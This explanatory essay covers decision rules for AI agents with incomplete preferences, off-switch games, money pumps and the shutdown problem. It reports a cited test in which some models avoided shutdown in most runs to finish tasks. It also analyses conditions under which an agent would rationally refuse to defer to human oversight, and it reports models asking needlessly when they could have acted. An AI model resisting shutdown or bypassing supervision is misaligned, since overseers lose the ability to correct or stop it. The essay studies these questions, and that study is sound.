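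The same two functions could describe an agent's ignorance about a traveller who has one definite taste. The agent could then ask the traveller, or give each function a probability and maximise expected utility. With equal probabilities, A and B would each have an expected utility of 5 and C would have 4. A traveller torn between money and time has no such probabilities to supply, so the agent needs another rule.

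### Rules for unranked options

The best-known rules disagree about these three tickets:

| Rule | Tickets it permits |
|---|---|
| Maximality | A, B or C |
| E-admissibility | A or B |
| Minimax regret | C |
| Maximin | C |
| Lexicographic priority, money first | A |
| Status quo | Whichever ticket the traveller already holds |

The economist Amartya Sen calls an option maximal if no available option is better, so all three tickets are maximal. The rule of choosing a maximal option assumes nothing about how the two utility functions compare, so it excludes very little.

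The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility, a rule that permits an option only if it is best under at least one weighting of the functions. If money has weight w and time has weight 1 − w, tickets A, B and C score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either A or B always scores at least 5, so C is never best. The rule assumes that a choice should make sense under some single weighting, even if nobody can say which.

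On this view, C is a worse choice than tossing a coin between A and B, because the coin toss has an expected utility of 5 on both functions and C has only 4 on both. If a traveller would still rather have C than the coin toss, this pair of utility functions does not represent their preferences.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses a narrower version that permits only options that are best under one of the original functions. This version would exclude C even if C were a better compromise, worth 6 on both functions, because C would then be best under equal weights but not under either function alone.

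Minimax regret favours compromises because it picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret under a utility function is how far it falls short of the best available option. Suppose A falls short by 10 on time, B by 10 on money, and C by 6 on both. The rule then picks C. This assumes that equal losses in money utility and time utility are comparable, but the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. If the time utilities were ten times as large, the maximum regrets would be 100 for A, 10 for B and 60 for C, and the agent would buy B.

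Regret also depends on what else is for sale. If B sells out, the maximum regret is 4 for A and 6 for C, so the agent buys A. An agent that compared A with C first would discard C, although it would choose C if it compared all three at once. This violates path independence, the requirement that narrowing down the options in stages does not change the result. Benavoli and colleagues describe it as a usual minimum requirement for rational choice.

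Maximin picks the option with the best worst case, which is C, because its lowest utility is 4 and the others' is zero. This rule requires the levels of the two functions to be comparable, but the zero point of a utility function is also arbitrary. Adding 100 to every time utility would make the lowest values 10 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C, and the agent would buy A. An agent could try to put both functions on a common scale by asking what the traveller would pay for each improvement, but a traveller who could answer reliably would already be close to having a complete ranking.

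Under lexicographic priority, the agent compares options on the most important function and uses the next one only to break ties. If money comes first, saving one dollar outweighs any layover, which violates the continuity axiom. The rule is more sensible when the top priority is a limit that several options can meet. For example, an agent could require a fare under $1,200 and then choose the qualifying ticket with the shortest layover.

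Benavoli and colleagues recommend lexicographic priority for instructions to stop. The agent compares plans on obedience first, and uses the quality of the work only to choose between equally obedient plans. Suppose instead that obeying an instruction to stop were worth 100 and finishing a task were worth 10. An agent with more than ten tasks left would gain by ignoring the instruction. Making obedience infinitely valuable would fix this, but every obedient plan would then have the same infinite value, so the agent couldn't tell good work from bad.

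They acknowledge that this is harder for vaguer rules. A strict priority on never killing anyone could stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee, because every drive risks a fatal accident.

Finally, an agent can keep the status quo unless another option is better on every function. Under this rule, the agent doesn't have to compare money with time, and it avoids some of the trades that a money pump relies on. But the result depends on where the traveller happened to start. If the traveller has no ticket yet and must be in Washington on Monday, keeping the status quo could mean missing the trip.

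The traveller's preferences over tickets do not determine which rule to use. An agent that picks C to limit regret has added a judgement about how to compromise, so it should tell the traveller what it traded off.

### Asking, changing the request or acting

An agent can avoid these rules if one option is best under every utility function, even when other parts of the ranking are missing. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built a test of language models on this idea. For each way of filling in the missing information, they worked out which options would be acceptable. The correct response then depends on how those sets overlap:

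- **Act** if at least one option is acceptable in every case.
- **Ask** if every case has an acceptable option but no option is acceptable in all of them.
- **Relax** if no option meets the requirements. The agent should propose the smallest permitted change and an option that satisfies the new requirements.

The last two call for different conversations. A traveller who has not said whether fare or layover matters more can settle the choice by saying which does. If no ticket meets the traveller's budget, learning more about layovers won't help.

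One of their examples has four people choosing an apartment together. A rank of 1 means a resident's first choice:

| Apartment | Rent | Commute | Ranks from residents 1 to 4 | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 36 minutes | 3, 3, 1, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 39 minutes | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 18 minutes | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7,000 | 52 minutes | 1, 1, 4, 2 | 4 |

Li and colleagues turned it into three pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act in one task and ask or relax in the other:

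- **Missing preference.** The group wants the apartment with the best worst rank. If resident 1 has not compared apartments 1 and 3, apartment 1 wins either way, so the agent should choose it. If resident 1 has not compared apartments 1 and 2, either could win, so the agent should ask.
- **Missing objective.** If the group wants either the lowest total of ranks or the most first choices, apartment 4 wins on both. If it might instead want the best worst rank, apartment 1 could win, so the agent should ask which objective applies.
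- **Conflicting requirements.** The group again wants the best worst rank. With a rent limit of 10,000 and a commute limit of 18 minutes, only apartment 3 qualifies. With a rent limit of 7,000, none does. The agent should propose raising the rent limit to 10,000 and taking apartment 3, or raising the commute limit to 52 minutes and taking apartment 4.

Li and colleagues compared four models on the same 4,320 tasks, half of which called for acting. Besides apartments, the tasks covered scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups of people so that no two would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. A program computed the correct answers and checked the responses, so the scores did not depend on another language model's judgement.

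| Model | Correct decision | Both decisions in a pair correct | Full answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.3% | 76.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.5% | 70.4% | 32.5% |

Most of the wrong decisions by the GPT-6 and Claude models came from failing to act when they could have. GPT-6 Astra made 303 of its 321 errors on tasks that called for acting, and Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors on those tasks. In one scheduling task, Claude asked a participant to compare two time slots, although a third slot was among the best whichever way the participant answered. Claude had spotted the missing comparison but did not check whether the answer could change its decision.

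The low scores for full answers are a poor measure of the models' judgement. GPT-6 Astra recognised all 720 requests that no option could satisfy, but the checker rejected every one of its full answers to them because the model had not put its chosen option in the required field. The original prompts had not clearly explained where to put it. On a subset of 2,160 tasks, a precise description of the format raised the share of accepted answers from 51% to 94% for GPT-6 Astra, from 32% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 51% to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

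More surprisingly, the format also affected the decisions. GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct decisions rose from 92.6% to 94.6% with the precise format, and to 97.6% when the prompt also asked for supporting evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. The other two models also improved, though not on every type of task. Developers could similarly have an agent list the best option under each reading of a request before it decides whether to ask for clarification.

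Reminding the models that they could ask or relax made little difference. Offering four complete answers to choose from helped GPT-6 Astra and Gemini, but Claude's rate of correct decisions fell from 90.6% to 83.4%, and its needless interventions nearly doubled.

These results seem to contradict the *ConInstruct* experiments, where models usually carried out conflicting instructions without mentioning the conflict. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues listed asking and relaxing among the possible answers, while the *ConInstruct* prompts only told models to follow the instruction. The newer test also used more capable models. An agent may therefore ask too rarely or too often, depending on the prompt.

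The test also simplifies the decision to ask. Each missing preference had a definite answer, and the prompts stated that an unspecified order was missing information and not a tie. A traveller with a preferential gap might reply that neither ticket is better, and the agent would still not know which to buy. The criterion also requires an option that is exactly best in every case. An agent that followed it would ask even if one ticket were never more than a dollar worse than the best, whereas an agent that weighed the value of the answer would buy that ticket.

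### Leaving the decision to the person

An agent can also propose an option and let the person accept or reject it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed when an agent benefits from doing this. In the game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can carry out a plan without permission, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

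*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, while doing nothing is worth zero. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If the assistant waits for Alice's decision, there is a 60% chance that she will approve, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 18.

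Waiting helps because Alice blocks the booking whenever it would make her worse off. If U is the value of a plan, waiting for a rational person is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least max(E[U], 0), the value of the agent's best decision alone. The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. For example, if the booking is worth between −10 and 90, acting immediately is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5.

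People also make mistakes. Suppose an agent thinks that a booking is worth 10 with probability c and −10 otherwise, with c above one half, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting immediately is worth 10(2c − 1), while waiting is worth

10[c(1 − e) − (1 − c)e] = 10(c − e).

Deferring to the person is better only if their error rate, e, is lower than 1 − c, where c is the agent's confidence in its own choice. An agent that is 90% sure should defer to someone who errs 5% of the time but not to someone who errs 20% of the time. An agent that is completely certain should not defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes.

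Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general result for a person who follows the logit choice rule. If the agent's belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction),

where π(U) is the probability that the person approves a plan of value U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision that overrules the agent's best guess. Waiting is more attractive if the agent is unsure and the person's approval responds strongly to the plan's value. It is less attractive if the agent has a strong opinion and the person often overrules it. A car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child an off switch.

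Making agents more uncertain than the evidence justifies does not solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such agents produced less value for their users, and the loss grew with the number of available actions.

### Supervision and uncertainty

The original off-switch game leaves out how the agent learns what the person wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the game to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality. Benavoli and colleagues object that this version treats an irrational person as someone who minimises their own utility, and that the agent still does not learn.

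They rework it as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. Here the message is a set of the person's past choices. The agent uses them to estimate a range of plausible utilities for each option. It then compares a new option with the status quo and decides whether to implement the new option, do nothing or defer. If it defers, the person chooses between the two, possibly with random errors. The best action depends on both players:

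| | Agent is certain of the person's utilities | Agent is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person is rational | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| Person is boundedly rational | Deferring is never best | It depends on the size of the errors and the uncertainty |

If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the agent will accept supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants. Even then, it may still reject supervision, because acting alone is better when the person makes mistakes often enough.

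Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned from 30 noisy choices. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the utilities never deferred, which follows directly from the theory. Agents that kept track of uncertainty sometimes did. The more useful finding is that rough estimates of uncertainty were good enough, since three ways of approximating it led to similar decisions.

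Neth doubts that real agents will meet the conditions for deferring. The argument for deferring assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an agent that expects to update badly can have a reason to refuse free information. Benavoli and colleagues reply that approximate updating still works better than ignoring uncertainty. Their simulations support this but do not prove it for more complex agents.

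Neth's other objection is that the agent might misunderstand the person's answer. In the first hotel example, waiting is better than booking immediately unless the assistant mistakes yes for no, or the reverse, more than about 31% of the time. In the second, where the assistant is already confident that Alice will like the hotel, an error rate of just over 1% makes booking immediately better. A small chance of misunderstanding can therefore undo the case for deferring when an agent is confident, which is also when a mistaken belief would do the most damage.

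In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber et al. (2025) found that when an agent and a person have different information, letting them communicate a limited amount never lowers the expected payoff but can make the agent defer less.

### When a forced choice looks like a mistake

An agent may misjudge how often a person errs. Benavoli and colleagues show that a rational person can seem error-prone if the agent never lets them say that two options are unranked. They assume that a person forced to choose between such options gives one utility function weight w and the other 1 − w, and that w varies from one choice to the next.

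Suppose the traveller's weight on money averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Forced to choose between tickets A and B, the traveller picks each half the time. Between A and C, the traveller picks A whenever w is above 0.4, which happens about 84% of the time. The general formula is approximately

P(x over y) = Φ( [ū(x) − ū(y)] / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|) ),

where ū is the average of the two utilities at the usual weight, τ is the standard deviation of the weight, and d₁ and d₂ are the differences between x and y on each function. As before, Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

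This resembles the Gaussian error model that Benavoli and colleagues use for bounded rationality, except that the noise depends on how much the two functions disagree. A ticket D worth 3 on both functions would have an average utility 1 below C's, the same gap as between A and C, but the traveller would always pick C over D because C is better for both money and time. A model with one precision for every pair cannot fit both patterns. Erratic choices that appear only when options involve a trade-off are a sign of unranked options rather than carelessness.

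Confusing the two affects whether the agent defers. An agent that took the choices between A and C as evidence of a 16% error rate would stop deferring to the traveller once it was more than 84% sure of its own judgement, even though the traveller had made no mistakes.

Benavoli and colleagues make the same criticism of the usual method of aligning language models, in which people must pick the better of two answers and cannot call them incomparable. They prove that this can make a rational person look noisy. Their proof does not show how much of the disagreement in real training data comes from answers people cannot rank, and some of it surely comes from haste or misunderstanding.

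They propose letting people report that two options are incomparable and learning several utility functions from the replies. No alternative is then better than deferring to a rational person on every function. This guarantee is limited, because it leaves the agent undecided whenever the functions disagree. In the reworked game, the person keeps the status quo unless the new option is better on every function.

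Someone with a complete ranking might also answer "I can't say" if they can't detect a small difference between the tickets. More detail about the tickets could help that person choose, but any amount of detail might fail to help someone torn between money and time.

### The cost of interrupting people

Every proposal takes time to read and answer. In the hotel examples, waiting was worth 8 more than booking immediately when the assistant was unsure, and 0.5 more when it was confident. If having to answer reduces the value of waiting by 1 for Alice, the assistant should ask in the first case and book in the second.

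Benavoli and colleagues prove that if messages are penalised, an agent that is certain of a person's utilities never defers to that person, even if the person is rational. They conclude that people who value their supervisory role should not penalise messages. That advice suits decisions where an unnoticed error could be serious. It suits routine purchases poorly because it ignores the attention each message takes, and an agent that asks about every aisle seat saves its user little work.

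Frequent requests could also make supervision worse. A person who gets too many may approve proposals without reading them, which raises their error rate and makes deferring to them less useful. An agent that is 90% sure gains from asking a person who errs 5% of the time, but it would lose by asking if frequent requests raised that rate to 15%. Asking less often about minor matters may therefore help a person supervise the major ones better.

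Agents' developers may have different incentives. Benavoli and colleagues describe a "corporate" strategy in which the agent proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept, even if the improvement is small. Repeating this strategy produces many messages, and the researchers note that companies that charge by use earn more when people interact with a system often.

Whether the assistant should ask first depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as how much a message would interrupt the user. If the hotel allows free cancellation, the assistant can book a room and tell Alice afterwards, because she can still reject it. If a ticket is nonrefundable and includes a 26-hour layover, the traveller can usefully object only before the purchase.

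## Can an agent be exploited for having inconsistent or incomplete preferences?

If the traveller can exchange a ticket for a fee, a seller who knows the traveller's preferences could offer a series of exchanges that each look acceptable but together lose the traveller money. Some philosophers use these series, called money pumps, to argue that rational preferences must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Some AI researchers go further and predict that advanced systems will satisfy the axioms, because they would otherwise keep losing money.

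### A preference cycle at $1 a trade

The traveller with cyclic preferences chooses the shorter layover when fares differ by less than $150 and the cheaper flight when they differ by more. There are three tickets:

| Ticket | Fare | Layover |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $900 | 26 hours |
| Middle | $1,000 | 12 hours |
| Fast | $1,100 | 3 hours |

Suppose an agent holds the cheap ticket for the traveller and follows the same rule. A seller charges the difference in fare plus $1 for each exchange:

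1. Moving from cheap to middle costs $101 and saves 14 hours, so the agent accepts.
2. Moving from middle to fast costs $101 and saves nine hours, so it accepts again.
3. Moving from fast to cheap returns $199, which is more than $150, so it accepts once more.

The fares cancel out. The agent is back where it started, the traveller is $3 poorer, and the seller can begin again.

This pump works only if the agent will pay to get what it prefers. Here it would accept any fee below $50 per exchange. The agent's preferences must also stay the same throughout, and it must judge each offer as if no others will follow.

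An agent can avoid this exploitation if it knows that the seller will make exactly these three offers and reasons backwards from the last one, a method called backward induction. It would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with the cheap ticket again. It prefers the middle ticket, so it would refuse the second offer. It therefore accepts only the first offer and pays $1 for a ticket it wanted.

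However, Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows that a different series of offers defeats foresight. The seller announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Pay $1 and keep the cheap ticket.
2. Exchange the cheap ticket for the fast one, at the difference in fare.
3. Exchange the cheap ticket for the middle one, at the difference in fare.

At the third offer, the agent would take the middle ticket. The second offer is therefore a choice between the fast and middle tickets, and the agent would take the fast one. That makes the first offer a choice between the cheap ticket at an extra $1 and the fast ticket. The agent prefers the cheap ticket even at the extra $1, so it pays $1 for a ticket it already has, although it could have refused all three offers.

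Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump and describes a longer version in which the agent pays more than $1 million. The agent accepts the first offer and never reaches the others, so the pump is not open to a common objection to backward induction, which is that an agent may stop trusting its own judgement after making an irrational choice.

### Trading across a preferential gap

An agent with incomplete preferences can lose money even if its preferences contain no cycle. Let A⁺ be the ticket with the 26-hour layover at $880, A the same ticket at $900, and B a $1,400 ticket with a two-hour layover. The traveller prefers A⁺ to A but does not rank either against B. A seller offers to exchange A⁺ for B, and then B for A. The agent's preferences do not rule out either exchange, but if it makes both, it ends up with A, $20 worse off.

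The agent could also refuse either exchange without acting against its preferences. If it stops at B, the seller has merely swapped one ticket for another. Gustafsson therefore considers this a poor scheme for exploiting anyone, and constructs a stronger one called the Precaution Money Pump. The agent holds the cheap ticket at $880, and accepting any offer again ends the series:

1. Pay $5 and keep the cheap ticket.
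2. Pay $10 and keep the cheap ticket.
3. Exchange it for the expensive ticket, at a total price of $1,400.
4. Exchange it for the expensive ticket, at a total price of $1,410.

Suppose that differences of $10 are too small to settle the comparison between the two flights. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to refuse an option when refusing could lead to something worse and could not lead to anything better. The agent then reasons backwards:

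- At offer 4, it could choose either ticket.
- At offer 3, refusing could mean paying $1,410 for a ticket that costs $1,400 now, and could not lead to anything it prefers to that ticket. It would accept.
- At offer 2, it could either pay $10 or go on to buy the expensive ticket.
- At offer 1, refusing could mean paying $10 instead of $5, and could not lead to anything it prefers. It pays $5.

### The case for expected utility

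Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires all four axioms behind expected utility theory. For the independence axiom, he uses preferences like those in the Allais paradox. Suppose an agent prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The agent holds a two-stage gamble with a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where it has an 80% chance of winning $4,000, so its overall chance of winning is 20%.

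A seller offers to let the agent exchange the rest of its gamble for $3,000 if it reaches the second stage. The agent knows it would accept, which would turn its gamble into a 25% chance of $3,000. It prefers the original gamble, so it will pay $1 now to cancel the offer, even though it could keep that gamble for free by refusing the exchange later.

For continuity, Gustafsson finds only "almost" a money pump. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives the example of an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1% or smaller still. The agent gets very little for its money, but it gets something, so the loss is not guaranteed.

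The money pump against cyclic preferences works without completeness, but Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, continuity and the standard form of independence all assume it. If the argument for completeness fails, much of his case for expected utility fails too.

Two other assumptions matter for AI. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they would lead to a sure loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He also holds that a rational choice depends only on the options still available, so an agent should ignore offers that have expired.

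### A rule for avoiding the loss

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that an agent can keep its preferential gaps and avoid these losses if it never chooses an option that it ranks strictly below one it turned down earlier. If the agent has given up A⁺ for B and the seller then offers A, it refuses, because it prefers A⁺ to A. Keeping B is consistent with its preferences, since it does not prefer A to B.

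The rule also defeats the Precaution Money Pump. An agent that has refused the expensive ticket at $1,400 will not buy it for $1,410, so refusing the third offer is no longer risky. Similarly, an agent that has refused to pay $5 will not pay $10. It can therefore refuse every offer and keep its ticket for free.

Thornley proves that the rule never requires the agent to act against a strict preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it uses backward induction. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must choose between Y and Z. The agent prefers Y to Z, but the rule excludes Y because the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, the agent also prefers X to Z. Both options are then worse than X, and an agent that had looked ahead would not have turned down X to choose between them.

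An agent with cyclic preferences gives up more by planning. To keep the cheap ticket without paying anything in the Upfront Money Pump, it has to refuse all three offers. At the third, it strictly prefers the middle ticket and would pay almost $50 on top of the fare difference to get it, but sticking to the plan means turning down that exchange to save $1. Thornley's proof does not apply to this agent because the proof relies on transitivity.

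Gustafsson discusses a similar approach, in which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He accepts that this would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality does. By the fourth offer, the $1,400 ticket is gone, and he regards the missed opportunity as a sunk cost that gives the agent no reason to refuse the same ticket at $1,410. This is a serious objection to the claim that rationality requires the rule. It matters less for designing or predicting AI systems, because a developer could build the rule in, and following it would never make the agent give up something it prefers.

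Thornley also criticised AI safety researchers for citing "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to sure losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losses. The complete class theorem, also often cited, does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

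One critic replied that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a simple theorem about money pumps. Suppose an agent can name a price for any exchange, and would pay to move from x to y and from y to z. If it cannot be money-pumped, it must demand payment to move from z back to x. The critic acknowledged that an agent able to price every exchange already has complete preferences, and Thornley answered that the theorem rules out only cyclic preferences. They eventually agreed on the mathematics but not on whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

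### Committees with a veto

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. Any member can veto a trade that would make it worse off. If one member cares about money and another about time, the first vetoes the exchange of A⁺ for B, so the money pump never starts. This resembles the rule of keeping the status quo.

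The veto can also make the committee miss improvements. Suppose the committee holds A, and the seller will exchange A for B and then B for A⁺. The member that cares about money vetoes the first exchange, so the committee keeps A at $900 when it could have had the same ticket for $880.

Wentworth and a colleague later argued that the members would agree in advance to make both trades, since one would gain and the other would lose nothing. Similar agreements would fill in more of the missing preferences, until the committee behaved as if it had a single utility function.

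Thornley replied that an agent that foresees both trades can make them without completing its preferences. An agent that doesn't foresee them won't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change. A designer who foresees the trades might give the agent complete preferences, but could also choose not to.

Commitments do not always help either. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B. Either choosing B would have let it reach A⁺, a better version of A, or choosing A would have let it reach B⁺, a better version of B, and the two cases are equally likely. If the agent picks A with probability p, it misses a better version of the option it picked with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p.

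Wentworth's main objection was that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley suggested treating uncertain future trades as lotteries. For example, trading A for B might give the agent a 50% chance of being offered A⁺ later. The agent may not rank that lottery against A, in which case it may keep A.

Another participant thought this was a mistake, because giving up A would lead either to B, which is no worse than A, or to A⁺, which is better. Thornley replied that an agent that always reasoned this way would have cyclic preferences.

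### Will AI systems avoid exploitation?

Bales doubts that advanced AI systems will become immune to money pumps, even though developers will work hard to make these systems capable and losing money to pumps would make them less capable. Immunity has drawbacks, and its benefits may be small.

A system gains nothing from being immune to a money pump that nobody would use on it. An exploiter would have to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to make the necessary offers. They might find it easier to lie to the system, threaten it or trade on better information, none of which requires its preferences to be inconsistent. Company boards face heavy competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences.

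The work needed to make preferences perfectly consistent could instead go into improving other skills, such as financial reasoning. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable when a system represents the world in detail. A system with cyclic preferences may also prefer not to build a more consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that preferred A to C might pay to exchange C for A, which would be a waste by the original system's preferences.

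Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation will probably bring AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations where exploitation is likely. He leaves open whether AI systems are easier or harder to exploit than people. For example, an adversary with a system's source code might be able to search for weaknesses in its preferences.

### Language models and missing experiments

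Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models are open to money pumps because of how they produce answers. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and may have learned from text that supports several different rankings. In one of his examples, the model's answers reflect these probabilities:

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
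| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

Rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 60%, as do rankings that put B above C and rankings that put C above A. A model that always gives the most likely answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If the pattern holds when the questions include a small price, the model will pay for each exchange. A model that samples its answers can contradict itself even with only two rankings.

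The word "never" in Goldstein's title is too strong for some sets of options. If a model gives more than half its probability to one ranking, its most likely answers will all follow that ranking. Goldstein expects models to stay uncertain, because their training rewards them for spreading probability over different continuations. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports the idea that models combine several rankings, since no single ranking with independent noise could explain the inconsistencies it found. But cycles were rare when researchers tested large models on very different outcomes.

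Goldstein's argument also applies mainly to questions asked in separate conversations. Within a single conversation, a model can use its earlier answers to stay consistent. By this reasoning, a shopping agent that starts a new conversation for each offer is easier to exploit than one that keeps a record of its trades. Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system.

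No one appears to have published an experiment that led a language-model agent through a series of losing trades. Cycles in the preferences agents state across separate answers suggest that an agent could be exploited this way, but they do not show whether it would keep trading as its balance fell.

Such an experiment would also have to distinguish cyclic preferences from mistakes. An agent that follows one ranking but picks the better option 80% of the time would complete a losing loop in about 13% of attempts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) if it started from its lowest-ranked option. Goldstein's example model would complete one in about 22% of attempts (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) if it sampled each answer independently.

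### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Thornley defends incomplete preferences because he wants agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem from Thornley's 2024 work on why such agents are difficult to create.

In the theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. If it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, it will make a press less likely. If it prefers what it expects after a shutdown, it will try to get the button pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences and does not care about interfering with the button for its own sake.

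Exact indifference would remove both incentives, but a small change could bring one back. An agent indifferent between a five-hour run and a ten-hour run would prefer the longer one if it earned an extra dollar. A preferential gap can survive such changes. Thornley therefore proposes that agents should have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer earning $20 in five hours to earning $10 in five hours, but would have no preference between a five-hour run and a ten-hour run, so it would have no reason to pay to delay its shutdown.

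The money pump debate matters here because an agent that had to complete its preferences to avoid losses would lose this protection. Thornley's rule removes that pressure, but he acknowledges that an agent may not mind if the gaps in its preferences turn into preferences, since it does not currently disprefer the choices that would follow. It might therefore do nothing to preserve the gaps that keep it safe.

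Thornley and colleagues have trained agents to behave in roughly this way. In the version Thorstad describes, agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to make the run last longer. Training encouraged them to vary the length of their runs and to collect as many coins as possible for each length. They scored close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad argues that this approach carries a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100. An agent that chooses each length half the time collects 50.5 coins on average, while one that always chooses the long run collects 100. The first agent would still get a perfect score on the training measure, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. The researchers acknowledge that this measure differs from usefulness in the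 ordinary sense.

He also questions whether the problem requires a solution with such drawbacks. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to comply. This is less reassuring if the agent is very confident in its own judgement, since it may treat the request as a mistake.

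The experimental evidence on whether models resist shutdown is mixed. Thorstad cites a test of thirteen models in which three, including GPT-5, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs to finish a set of maths problems. In a separate test, the behaviour disappeared when the instructions explained exactly how to allow the shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues recommend giving obedience to stop instructions strict lexicographic priority. An agent with this priority could prefer longer and more productive runs until someone asked it to stop, but its preferences would violate continuity.

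## How can conflicting preferences be combined?

Suppose three colleagues have to travel together and ask one agent to book their flights. They want different tickets and none of them is mistaken, so the agent has to weigh their wishes against each other. A different problem arises when a single source gives contradictory answers. For example, a language model asked which flight a traveller would prefer might pick whichever one the prompt lists first. The agent should try to remove this effect of order. Averaging is a common response to both problems. It can produce a compromise between people or correct for errors, but it can also hide a disagreement that the agent needs to know about.

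### How consistent people form an inconsistent group

The colleagues can choose the cheap ticket with a 26-hour layover, the mid-priced one with a 12-hour layover, or the fast one with a three-hour layover. Ana wants to save money. Ben will pay extra to avoid a night in an airport, but no more than he has to. Chloe wants to arrive quickly or, failing that, to have a full day in the stopover city.

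| Colleague | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cheap | Middle | Fast |
| Ben | Middle | Fast | Cheap |
| Chloe | Fast | Cheap | Middle |

Each ranking is transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Ana and Chloe prefer cheap to middle, Ana and Ben prefer middle to fast, and Ben and Chloe prefer fast to cheap. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it. If the agent holds a vote between two tickets and then puts the winner against the third, the third ticket always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the flight.

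In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. Consider any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, whatever those rankings happen to be. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two. (The logit choice rule has a property of the same name, but that one concerns an individual's choice probabilities.)
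- **No dictator.** No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Majority voting meets all three conditions, but as the example of the colleagues shows, it sometimes fails to produce a ranking. A rule can get around Arrow's theorem by letting other options affect the comparison of A and B, using information about how strongly people feel, or choosing by lot without ranking anything. Researchers have proposed versions of all three approaches for language models.

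### What one reward score does with disagreement

Developers face this problem on a large scale when they train language models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give each response a score. Developers then train the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats disagreement as noise around a single shared scale.

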